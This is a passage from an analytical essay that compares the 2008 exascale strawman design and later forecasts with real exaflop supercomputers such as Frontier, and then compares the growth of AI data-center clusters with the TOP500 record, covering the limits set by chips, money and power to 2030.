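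Stacked memory reduces the largest of these uses of energy. The manufacturer piles memory chips on top of one another and puts the stack in the same package as the processor, millimeters away. Signals then travel over thousands of short wires, which takes far less energy per bit than sending them over a few long ones. Kogge had made the same recommendation in 2009, concluding that interconnect dominated energy use and that designers had to use memory on the same board or in stacks. Frontier, El Capitan, Aurora, JUPITER and LineShine all have stacked memory. However, JASON's numbers are projections, and the TOP500 records one power figure for a whole machine, so nobody can tell from the list how much energy stacked memory saves.

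The evidence for better links between processors is indirect. In the typical supercomputer that Kogge described in 2009, the processors used 56 percent of the power, the routers 33 percent and the memory 9 percent. Cozma quotes 690 watts for each LX2, so LineShine's 45,360 processors would draw 31.3 megawatts, or 74 percent of the machine's total. The network, any memory outside the processor packages and the power supplies share the remaining 26 percent, so the network almost certainly takes a smaller share than it did in 2009. The comparison is rough because the 690 watts is a rating rather than a measurement and includes the stacked memory.

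Some of that change comes from using fewer, larger processors, which need fewer links. Liquid cooling made such processors possible. Water can carry away far more heat from a small area than air, so a package can draw 690 watts and sit close to others. In 2022 Frontier averaged about 285 kilowatts per cabinet across its 74 cabinets, compared with the 116 kilowatts planned for each of the strawman's racks.

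### Frontier and the strawman design

The DARPA panel's 2008 strawman design can now be compared with a real exaflop machine, Frontier. Frontier is on the TOP500 list with 9,066,176 cores. Each node has a 64-core processor and four GPUs that count as 220 cores each, so the machine has 9,604 nodes and 38,416 GPUs.

| | Strawman, 2008 | Frontier, 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (exaflop/s) | 1.0 | 2.06 |
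| Power (megawatts) | 67.7 | 24.6 |
| Picojoules per peak operation | 68 | 12 |
| Main processor chips | 223,872 | 38,416 GPUs |
| Peak speed per chip (teraflop/s) | 4.5 | about 53 |
| Memory (petabytes) | 3.6 | about 10 |
| Memory per flop/s of peak (bytes) | 0.0036 | about 0.005 |

Frontier uses between a fifth and a sixth of the strawman's energy per peak operation. The difference may be smaller. If each of the strawman's multiply-adds counts as two operations, as on the TOP500, the strawman would need about 34 picojoules per operation, 2.8 times as much as Frontier.

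Better manufacturing could account for nearly all of that smaller factor. The panel projected that the energy of an arithmetic operation would fall by a factor of 2.9 between 2013 and 2019. Applying this to 34 picojoules gives 12, which is Frontier's figure. The match is partly luck, since the energy of moving data was not expected to fall as quickly. Still, it suggests that the panel's design was sound and that its main limitation was the date DARPA had set.

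The panel was further off about the size of a chip, and so was JASON in 2013. JASON expected each processor to improve only as fast as its number of cores, 64-fold between 2008 and 2020, so an exaflop machine would need 16 times as many processors as Roadrunner. Frontier has about three times as many GPUs as Roadrunner had accelerators (12,960). Each GPU package contains two large pieces of silicon, but even if each piece is counted as a chip, Frontier has about a third as many chips as the strawman.

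The panel expected energy-efficient memory chips too early. JASON's estimate for 2013 was 30 picojoules per bit, ten times the panel's figure. At that rate, the strawman design's memory would have drawn nearly 40 megawatts and the whole machine about 100 megawatts.

Kogge's 2009 warning that a system at 80 gigaflops per watt could not make "ANY memory references" turned out to be too strict. He based it on technology he expected for 2017. The LX2 processor, which has stacked memory in its package, reaches 87 gigaflops per watt at its rated power and peak speed. The two figures are compatible only because programs like HPL rarely read from memory. A program that accessed memory for every operation would run far below the peak and far below 80 gigaflops per watt, which was Kogge's concern.

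His warning about parallelism held, since LineShine has to complete almost 1.8 billion operations in every clock cycle to reach its peak.

### Memory and bandwidth

Frontier has about 10 petabytes of memory, half of it stacked beside the GPUs and half ordinary memory attached to the general-purpose processors. That is a fifth of the 50 petabytes that JASON considered realistic for an exaflop machine. El Capitan has less than 6 petabytes, and Aurora comes closest with about 20. All three machines are faster than one exaflop/s at peak, so they fall even further short in memory relative to speed. Frontier has about a tenth of JASON's figure for memory per flop/s.

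At JASON's assumed price of $1 per gigabyte, 50 petabytes of memory would have cost $50 million, an affordable part of a $600 million machine. But the power savings come from stacked memory, which costs much more per gigabyte and has to fit inside the processor package. LineShine has 32 gigabytes of it in each package, or about 1.5 petabytes in total. Buyers could add cheaper memory farther from the processor, as Oak Ridge did, but reading it takes more time and energy.

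Bandwidth fell short by a similar margin. In the exascale target that JASON tabulated, each 2-teraflop/s node could read 1 terabyte per second, or half a byte per operation. Frontier's GPUs can read about 0.06 bytes per operation, an eighth as much.

The power limit made the original goal of reading half a byte from memory per operation nearly impossible. At the 5 to 10 picojoules per bit that JASON expected by 2020, reading those 4 bits would use 20 to 40 picojoules. At exascale, memory traffic alone would therefore have used 20 to 40 megawatts, when the limit for the whole machine was 20. At Frontier's ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic, the same calculation gives 2 to 5 picojoules per operation, which leaves power for everything else. Designers met the efficiency target largely by building machines with low memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed.

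This barely lowers HPL scores but greatly lowers HPCG scores. The table divides each machine's HPCG score by the power it drew on HPL. JUPITER has no HPCG result.

| Machine | HPL (gigaflops per watt) | HPCG speed (petaflop/s) | HPCG speed as a share of HPL speed | HPCG (gigaflops per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 14.8 | 16.00 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Frontier | 55.0 | 14.05 | 1.0% | 0.57 |
| Aurora | 26.2 | 5.61 | 0.6% | 0.14 |
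| El Capitan | 60.9 | 17.41 | 1.0% | 0.59 |
| LineShine | 52.1 | 22.00 | 1.0% | 0.52 |

El Capitan is four times as energy-efficient on HPL as Fugaku, which first led the list in 2020, but only about 10 percent more efficient on HPCG. LineShine is slightly less efficient than Fugaku on HPCG. Fugaku's designers gave each processor about 0.3 bytes of memory bandwidth per operation, five times Frontier's ratio, and accepted much lower HPL performance per watt. For programs that resemble HPCG, the exaflop machines are hardly more energy-efficient than Fugaku, which never reached an exaflop on HPL.

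A high ratio of HPCG to HPL speed can also be misleading. SoftBank's CHIE-4 reaches 2.8 percent of its HPL speed on HPCG, well above the exaflop machines, partly because its B200 chips have fast memory and partly because they are weak in 64-bit arithmetic, which lowers the HPL score.

El Capitan's HPCG result corresponds to about 1,700 picojoules per operation. At that rate, an exaflop on HPCG would take 1.7 gigawatts, which is within Kogge's range for a conventional design. This estimate is probably too high, because the arithmetic units idle during HPCG and the machine should draw less power than it does on HPL. Even at half that power, an exaflop on HPCG would take more than 800 megawatts.

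## AI cluster data and projections compared with the supercomputer record

The performance of leading AI clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 per year between 2019 and early 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The TOP500 grew by a factor of 1.91 per year before 2008. About half of the growth in AI clusters came from adding chips, which depended on funding and electricity. If the trends continued until June 2030, the largest cluster would have about 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. In late 2026 the largest site was ahead of this projection, but the largest one under construction would need only about 3 gigawatts.

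### How Pilz and colleagues found the clusters

AI companies rarely submit their clusters to the TOP500, so Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and repeated the search for each country and year. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the results. The researchers looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. They also drew on company announcements, TOP500 machines with many GPUs, and a list of clusters that had trained well-known AI models.

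A system qualified if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to training AI models, and had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it began operating. The researchers found 501 such systems from 2019 onward and estimated growth rates from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating. Each system counts once in the fit, which avoids a weakness of TOP500 trend lines, which count a long-standing record holder again on every list.

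The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI cluster capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments better than companies. It covers the largest systems better, including about half of the clusters used for the 25 largest training runs.

| Quantity, for leading AI clusters | Annual growth factor | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
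| Peak performance (16-bit) | 2.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 | 1.25 to 1.43 |

A factor of 2.5 per year means doubling about every nine months. Company-owned clusters grew faster, by a factor of 2.7 per year, while government and university clusters grew by a factor of 1.9. The intervals are narrow because they measure only the scatter of the systems in the fit and don't account for systems the search missed.

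The speed of the single fastest system grew by a factor of only 1.48 per year between June 2019, when it was Summit, and June 2024, when it was a Meta cluster with seven times Summit's 16-bit speed. The TOP500's No. 1 has grown at about the same rate since 2015. Nine months later Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, was eight times as fast as the Meta cluster. Some of this jump probably comes from missing data. Epoch AI, where several of the study's researchers work, has since estimated that by August 2024 a Google site in Nebraska had more than three times the capacity of that Meta cluster.

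The starting date matters here, as it did for the exascale forecasts. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 well above the later trend, but left them out of the fit because they had little data for those years. Including them would probably have lowered the estimated growth rate.

The AI cluster study compares its result with a growth factor of 1.45 per year for the TOP500's fastest machine between 1994 and 2023, a figure it takes from another study. That figure is too low for the whole period, since the top speed grew by a factor of 1.78 per year from the first No. 1 system in June 1993 to Frontier in June 2022. The lower figure fits the years since 2015, so the performance of AI clusters has grown much faster than that of recent supercomputers, but the difference is smaller when compared with supercomputer growth in the 1990s and 2000s.

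### Why these figures cannot stand beside HPL results

The AI figures are theoretical peaks in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the advertised speed of each. HPL scores are measured speeds in 64-bit arithmetic. No fixed conversion exists, because chips differ greatly in how much 64-bit hardware they have.

In a comparison by Pilz and colleagues, Microsoft's Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL. Its peak in 8-bit arithmetic is nearly seven times as high, because Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips designed for low precision. In March 2025, El Capitan led the TOP500 but had only 22 percent of Colossus's 16-bit speed.

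Epoch AI rates sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same 8-bit peak. Sites with the same rating can have very different 64-bit peaks. In late November 2026, Epoch AI rated the largest site at 1.475 million. If that site consisted entirely of H100s, its 64-bit peak would be about 99 exaflop/s, making it 45 times as fast as LineShine. With B200s, which are about 2.3 times as fast as H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, the peak would be 26 exaflop/s. With B300s, which have a similar 8-bit speed to B200s but little 64-bit hardware, it would be less than one exaflop/s.

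1.475 million H100-equivalents have a peak of 2.9 zettaflop/s in 8-bit arithmetic. By this looser measure, AI hardware has reached a zettaflop/s before Intel's 2027 date, which cannot be met on HPL.

Power figures also differ in what they include. Pilz and colleagues list Frontier at 40 megawatts, almost twice the 21.1 megawatts it drew in its first HPL run. Their figure is the peak requirement of the whole facility, including the cooling and power conversion that TOP500 figures exclude.

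Growth rates are easier to compare than levels because a constant difference in definition cancels out, but precision is not constant. Counting each company cluster at the fastest precision its chips offer, from 32 down to 8 bits, raises the annual growth factor from 2.7 to 3.0. Over the six years of the study, the difference compounds to a factor of about 1.9, roughly the gain from a single move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

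### Growth since 2024

Epoch AI has since built a second dataset, which covers data centers rather than clusters. Its researchers use satellite images, permits and company statements. They often estimate a site's power from the size of its cooling equipment, then estimate its computing capacity from that power and the chips its owner usually uses.

Growth has been faster by this measure. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. In September it found that the record for power had grown by a factor of 2.3 per year, doubling every ten months, according to the research list in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

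| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 760,000 |
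| November 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

The record has changed hands often and risen in fairly small steps, because several companies are building at once and open their sites in stages. The TOP500's No. 1 series is much more erratic. But the factor of 3.3 comes from only ten observations over less than two years. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and capacities within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth factors fell between 2.3 and 5.1. That range includes the earlier study's 2.5, so the evidence that growth has sped up is weak.

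The June report also projected the size of individual sites, and six were due to have more than 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of November. According to the figures Epoch AI gave at that date, Amazon's New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had almost exactly their projected capacity, and Colossus 2 had a third more than projected. Prometheus was due to reach a million in October but had 770,000. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to open with almost a million in mid-November but was not among the five largest.

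Epoch AI had expected the record to stay near Colossus 2's projected 1.1 million until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2's expansion has ended that plateau for now. The June trend line gives about 1.46 million for the end of November, almost exactly Colossus 2's new rating.

That agreement depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Three days before publishing the new rating, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts. Afterward, it listed 1,246 megawatts, an increase that reflects updated data rather than three days of construction.

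### The projection to 2030 and the sites of 2026

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power. They extended each trend separately and rounded the results heavily.

| June of | 16-bit performance (H100-equivalents) | Chips | Power (gigawatts) | Hardware cost (billions of 2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
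| 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0.6 | 14 |
| 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 | 25 |
| 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 | 50 |
| 2029 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 | 100 |
| 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 | 200 |

By November 2026, Colossus 2 had passed the performance projected for June 2027. The newer ratings use 8-bit speed, but this makes little difference for recent Nvidia chips because, like the H100, they are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. The site's 1,246 megawatts of IT power exclude cooling. With Epoch AI's usual allowance of 20 to 40 percent, the whole site needs about 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts, which is also more than projected for mid-2027.

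Chip counts and costs are harder to find. Heffernan (2026) cites Epoch AI in *Musk and Colossus*, an article on a trading-news site, and puts the Memphis campus at 670,000 chips, 1.29 gigawatts of IT power and $48.7 billion of capital. These totals apparently combine Colossus 1 and 2. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is hardware. At that ratio, hardware would account for about $33 billion of the two sites' capital. Both the chip count and the cost are ahead of the projection for mid-2027.

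The comparison favors the view that the projection is too low, because a data center is not necessarily a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network links them, and the owner may divide them among several users. The largest cluster in Colossus 2 may therefore be smaller than the site's rating.

Sites now under construction would keep pace with the projection until 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the five largest by planned size, led by Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Fairwater should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power when complete in the second quarter of 2028, or roughly 2.7 gigawatts with cooling, compared with 2 gigawatts in the projection. Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

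The data is sparse beyond 2028. The projected 9 gigawatts would be more than three times Fairwater's planned power, and Epoch AI lists no site with even half that power. The lack of such a site is only weak evidence against the projection, because the dataset includes a planned site only once construction has started, and builders can turn empty land into an operating site in less than two years. Construction of a site for June 2030 could therefore start as late as 2028.

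The largest proposal is SpaceX's Colossus 3 in Cochise County, Arizona. The company has asked for up to 6 gigawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The county had planned to vote on December 9, and the state's attorney general had asked it to wait.

### More chips and faster chips

The TOP500's editors split performance growth into the number of sockets and the performance of each socket, and a similar split works for AI clusters. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 per year, and their product, 2.56, is close to the measured growth factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, half of the growth came from adding chips. Before 2008, added sockets supplied about 40 percent of the TOP500's growth, so AI clusters have depended slightly more on adding processors.

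At these rates, performance grows 110-fold in five years. On the TOP500, the annual growth factor for sockets fell from 1.29 to 1.07 after 2008. If the number of chips in a leading AI cluster also grew by a factor of only 1.07 per year, performance would grow about 15-fold in five years, and the 110-fold gain would take almost nine years.

The table adds several other cases, calculated from the growth factors above.

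| Assumption | Annual growth factor | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and speed per chip both keep growing by 1.6 | 2.56 | 110-fold |
| Chip count grows by 1.6 for three years, then by 1.07 | 2.56, then 1.71 | 49-fold |
| Chip count grows by 1.07 | 1.71 | 15-fold |
| Chip count grows by 1.07 and speed per chip by 1.38 | 1.48 | 7-fold |
| Power stays constant | 1.34 | 4.3-fold |
| Hardware budget stays constant | 1.32 | 3.9-fold |

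The fourth case uses the rate at which AI chips in general have improved in 16-bit arithmetic. Leading clusters have improved faster, probably because their owners buy the best chips available.

The last two cases show that the socket comparison sets a fairly mild limit. It restricts the number of chips, but each new chip costs more and draws more power than the one it replaces. Dividing the growth factors shows that cost per chip rises by about 19 percent per year and power per chip by about 25 percent. An owner who added 7 percent more chips every year would therefore need to increase the budget by 27 percent and the power supply by a third each year. With a fixed budget or power supply, the number of chips would have to fall, and performance would grow only about fourfold.

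Speed per chip is also an imperfect measure of technical progress. Some of the gain from the H100 to the B200 comes from putting two large pieces of silicon in each package instead of one.

Growth since early 2025 seems to have come even more from adding chips. In 19 months the number of chips at SpaceXAI's Memphis sites grew from 200,000 to 670,000 (Heffernan's figure), a factor of about 2.2 per year. The two sites together had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or about two per chip, which implies that speed per chip grew by a factor of about 1.6 per year, as before. By this rough estimate, added chips supplied about 60 percent of the growth. The estimate covers one company, combines two sites and uses a weak source for the chip count.

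### The case for caution

A performance trend that depends partly on buying more hardware continues only while buyers can keep increasing their purchases. The exascale forecasts required 16 times as many sockets per machine in 11 years. The 2030 projection assumes 10 times as many chips, 30 times as much power and almost 30 times as much spending in about five years.

Most of the lead that AI clusters have over supercomputers comes from greater use of electrical power, which AI companies, unlike laboratories, were willing to double every year. The clusters' performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 per year, and Pilz and colleagues calculate 1.31 for the most efficient machines on the TOP500. That difference explains about 4 percent of the gap between the growth in AI cluster performance, a factor of 2.5 per year, and the TOP500's 1.46 since 2015. The comparison mixes 16-bit peak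 performance with measured 64-bit performance, but the conclusion would hold even with a fairly large error.

Other sources of growth are limited too. Using half as many bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed, but designers have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and, for some uses, to 4. Longer training runs have also helped developers train larger models on a given cluster. The largest runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 per year, and Pilz and colleagues calculate that at this rate they would last 16 months in 2030, longer than is worthwhile.

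A slowdown can also take years to become visible. In the TOP500, a few very large purchases kept the 2008 slowdown from showing in the average speed until 2013. Data on the largest AI sites would also be slow to show a slowdown, because typical clusters could stop growing some time before the largest ones did.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The strongest reason to expect a different outcome is that AI clusters can earn money. The Department of Energy bought Frontier for $600 million from a budget that Congress set, and a faster machine earned the department no revenue to buy the next one. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times its level five months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). As long as revenue grows like this, spending on clusters can grow with it.

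AI spending is already far larger than any supercomputing budget. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Forecasts have tended to be too low. In January, analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending for 2026, but by July they expected about $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026).

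Companies can also cut spending faster than governments. Government budgets for supercomputers grew slowly but rarely collapsed, while a company can halve its orders within a year if revenue falls short of expectations. Projections based on the supercomputer record may therefore underestimate both the growth of AI clusters over the next few years and how abruptly that growth would slow.

AI companies also have no equivalent of the laboratories' 20-megawatt limit, and Colossus 2 exceeds that limit 62-fold. The laboratories had to worry about the electricity bill, but electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI site. At the $1 million per megawatt-year that the Department of Energy's planners assumed in 2009, a gigawatt would cost $1 billion a year, compared with $44 billion to build the site. Companies care much more about how soon they can get power than about its price.

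A company can also divide its training across several sites, which a laboratory could not do for an HPL record. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 this way, and expect the practice to spread as power becomes scarce. Epoch AI was more cautious in June 2026, calling clusters that span several campuses uncommon and saying developers had demonstrated them only below the largest scale. If the method works well, growth at the largest single site could slow without much effect on AI training. Dividing the training would not reduce the total power or money a company needs.

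Pilz and colleagues avoided the main mistake of the exascale forecasts by projecting chips, cost and power separately and asking whether each requirement was plausible. They concluded that the power requirement, 9 gigawatts, might not be. By contrast, a reader in 2008 could not have learned from the TOP500 trend line that it required 16 times as many sockets.

The comparison with the TOP500 is therefore more useful for identifying what could end AI cluster growth than for predicting when it will end. A slowdown like the one in 2008 is unlikely before 2028, because companies have already begun building the sites needed to sustain growth until then. Whether growth continues after that depends on purchases that no one has made yet.

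### When chips, money or power would run out

Chip supply seems least likely to limit the size of a single cluster. Pilz and colleagues use an earlier estimate that chip production could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 per year until 2030. Starting from 2 to 4.5 million chips in 2024, they calculate an output of 7.4 to 144 million in 2030, of which a cluster of 2 million chips would use 1 to 27 percent. Several companies will want such clusters at the same time, and the range is too wide to support firm conclusions about the industry as a whole. In China, where US export controls restrict access to the best chips, supply probably limits growth already. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

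The cost is more disputed. For the 2030 cluster, Pilz and colleagues add about $90 billion for buildings and equipment to the $200 billion of hardware, for a total of about $290 billion. A later estimate by Epoch AI (2025), $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power, gives a similar total of about $260 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the upper figure given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the cluster would cost $450 billion. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, so one company could probably afford such a site over several years. Paying it off would be harder, because $290 billion spread over five years is $58 billion a year before electricity and staff, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026.

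In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by 23 percent.

That forecast was right. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that third-quarter capital spending exceeded operating cash flow by $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. The four companies were $26 billion short in total. Capital spending overtook operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta earlier than Epoch AI's trend lines had suggested, though a $5.2 billion European fine contributed to Alphabet's shortfall. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12 percent after its results, their largest one-day drop.

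Once companies run out of spare cash, further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. If spending on the largest clusters could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, at 23 percent a year, performance would grow about 11-fold in five years, less than the 15-fold gain in the socket comparison.

Lenders have been willing to lend so far. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's sites and concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of these chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. The main portion of this protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion, which ranks behind the protected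 debt for repayment, pays 8.5 percent.

The loans show that investors will finance a company whose revenue is growing very fast, especially when a supplier shares the risk. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI revenue growth slowed, because Broadcom's income would then suffer along with its customers'.

The Information took the opposite view, describing capital as the main bottleneck. It based this on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out computing power and have much less cash than Amazon or Microsoft. Both views could be correct if money limits the smaller builders first. According to 王, the rating agency S&P expects six of the largest companies to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by about 2029. On that forecast, builders would depend on outside money while the projected hardware cost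 of the leading cluster rises from $14 billion to $25 billion. Their cash flow would recover only around the time that cost reaches $100 billion.

Pilz and colleagues considered power the most likely constraint. They thought a 2-gigawatt cluster was feasible in 2028 but expected a 9-gigawatt cluster in 2030 to face problems with permits, equipment and local opposition. They knew of no industrial site that used several gigawatts. A joint report by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI gave a lower estimate for 2030, with training one leading model requiring more than 4 gigawatts, according to Modern Power Systems. It also projected that total AI power use in the United States would grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50.

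In the United States, a 9-gigawatt cluster would be difficult to power mainly because so much electricity would have to reach one site within a few years. It would add only about 1.5 percent to the average load on the national grid, since Epoch AI equates 30 gigawatts with about 5 percent of that load. In Britain, the same cluster would add more than a quarter.

Construction plans point to slower growth in power. If Fairwater in Wisconsin is the largest site in mid-2028, the record will have grown by a factor of about 1.5 per year from its level in November 2026, compared with 2.3 per year since 2024. Owners may still expand their sites or start new ones, so the true rate will probably be higher. But delays are common. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be complete by September 2027, and a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028. Fitzgerald (2026) reports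 in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity.

Local opposition has grown but has not yet stopped most projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of American adults opposed an AI data center in their area. The site lists eight projects that opponents had contested, blocked or forced companies to cancel, compared with 96 in operation or under construction.

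Announced power supplies are also somewhat doubtful. On November 29, 2026, Musk said that a new grid connection would bring almost another gigawatt to Colossus 2. The utility involved, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had given no figure or date, and the last supply it had publicly approved was a little over 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).
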